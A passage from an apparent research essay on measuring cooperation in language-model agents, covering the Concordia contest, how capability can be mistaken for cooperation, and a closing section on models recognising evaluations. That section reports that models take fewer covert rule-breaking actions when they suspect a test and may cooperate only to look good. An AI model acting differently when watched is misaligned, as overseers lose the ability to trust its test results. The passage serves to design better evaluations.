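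*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that put agents into unfamiliar social situations described in words, such as haggling or organising collective action by workers. The organisers chose situations in which an agent does well if and only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. They scored an agent by the share of players in its group who ended up playing cooperative strategies together. Some groups consisted mostly of copies of the agent, and in others it was a minority among strangers with habits such as stubbornness or naive generosity.

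Contestants submitted only the software around a language model, such as its memory or planning steps, so nobody could win by using a stronger model. This removes one way that capability could be mistaken for cooperation. The agents had moderate success at negotiation but did much worse when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

A high Concordia score means that an agent can recognise a joint gain and get others to share in it, including in situations its designers had not seen. It does not show that the agent would give up anything for others, because in these scenarios an agent that serves its own goal well also cooperates. Contestants also knew how the organisers would score them and designed their agents accordingly. A low score does not reveal an agent's disposition either, since a well-meaning agent that cannot persuade anyone would also score low.

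### Separating the two scores

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models and found that scores on a number of safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a developer could present capability gains as progress on safety. A developer could also present them as progress on cooperation by publishing results only from games in which cooperating is in a player's own interest.

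The simplest correction is to report a capability score beside the cooperation score. Mukobi and colleagues did this with a basic proficiency score, which averages the share of a model's replies in the right format, the share of its orders that were legal, and the share of supply centres the players had occupied. Most models did well on it, although their welfare scores differed widely and several had welfare scores no better than random play. But correct formatting and legal orders are only a small part of playing Diplomacy. A better capability score would test the skills that the cooperative plan requires, such as foreseeing an attack or working out what disarmament earns over ten years.

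Researchers can also compare models of equal skill by choosing ones with similar scores on a capability probe. Or they can switch one feature, such as Claude's extended thinking, on and off in the same model, which keeps its training the same but can still change its skill in the game. Fitting a line through cooperation and capability scores and seeing which models lie above it may apply more widely, but the line is very uncertain with only a handful of models.

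The most informative addition is a set of games in which skilled play and cooperation require different actions. The table shows how much we would expect four kinds of agent to cooperate when nobody has told them what to aim for.

| Agent | Game in which cooperation pays the player | One-shot game in which defection pays the player |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled egoist | High | Low |
| Skilled cooperator | High | High, if it trusts its partner |
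| Unskilled egoist | Uneven | Higher than a skilled egoist's |
| Unskilled cooperator | Uneven | Lower than a skilled cooperator's |

Benchmarks like Concordia fill only the first column, where both skilled agents look alike. The modern models in *CoopEval* resemble the skilled egoist, but their prompt told them to maximise their own points. Running both columns again without a stated goal would be more revealing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in Li and Shirado's one-shot games, where the prompt stated no goal, look more like the skilled cooperator's. Those results would also fit a model that always picks the cooperative-sounding option, so the set of games should include one like the earlier game with an MPCR of 0.1.

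### Models that recognise a test

Adjusting for a capability score does not correct for models noticing that they are being tested, because more capable models are also better at noticing. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use.

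Recognizing an evaluation matters only if it changes what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning mentions that they may be in an evaluation than when it doesn't. The same could happen with cooperation, though a study of covert actions can't establish that it does.

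Models can easily tell that a laboratory game is a test. Li and Shirado's instructions began by telling each model that it was participating in a study, and a table of payoffs with options called A0 and A1 doesn't look like a customer's request. A model that thinks it is taking a safety test may cooperate to look good, while one that thinks it is taking a game theory exam may defect to get the right answer. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from their training data that cooperation is the best policy in repeated games.

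Researchers can check whether a model cooperates more when it thinks it is being tested by presenting the same payoffs as a table and as a realistic task, such as two purchasing agents deciding whether to share a supplier's price list. In separate copies of the context, they can ask the model how likely it is that the situation is a test. If cooperation is high only in the versions the model identifies as tests, its score on those versions predicts poorly how it will behave in use. Asking a model what it would do if the situation were real is a weaker check, because the question itself suggests a test.
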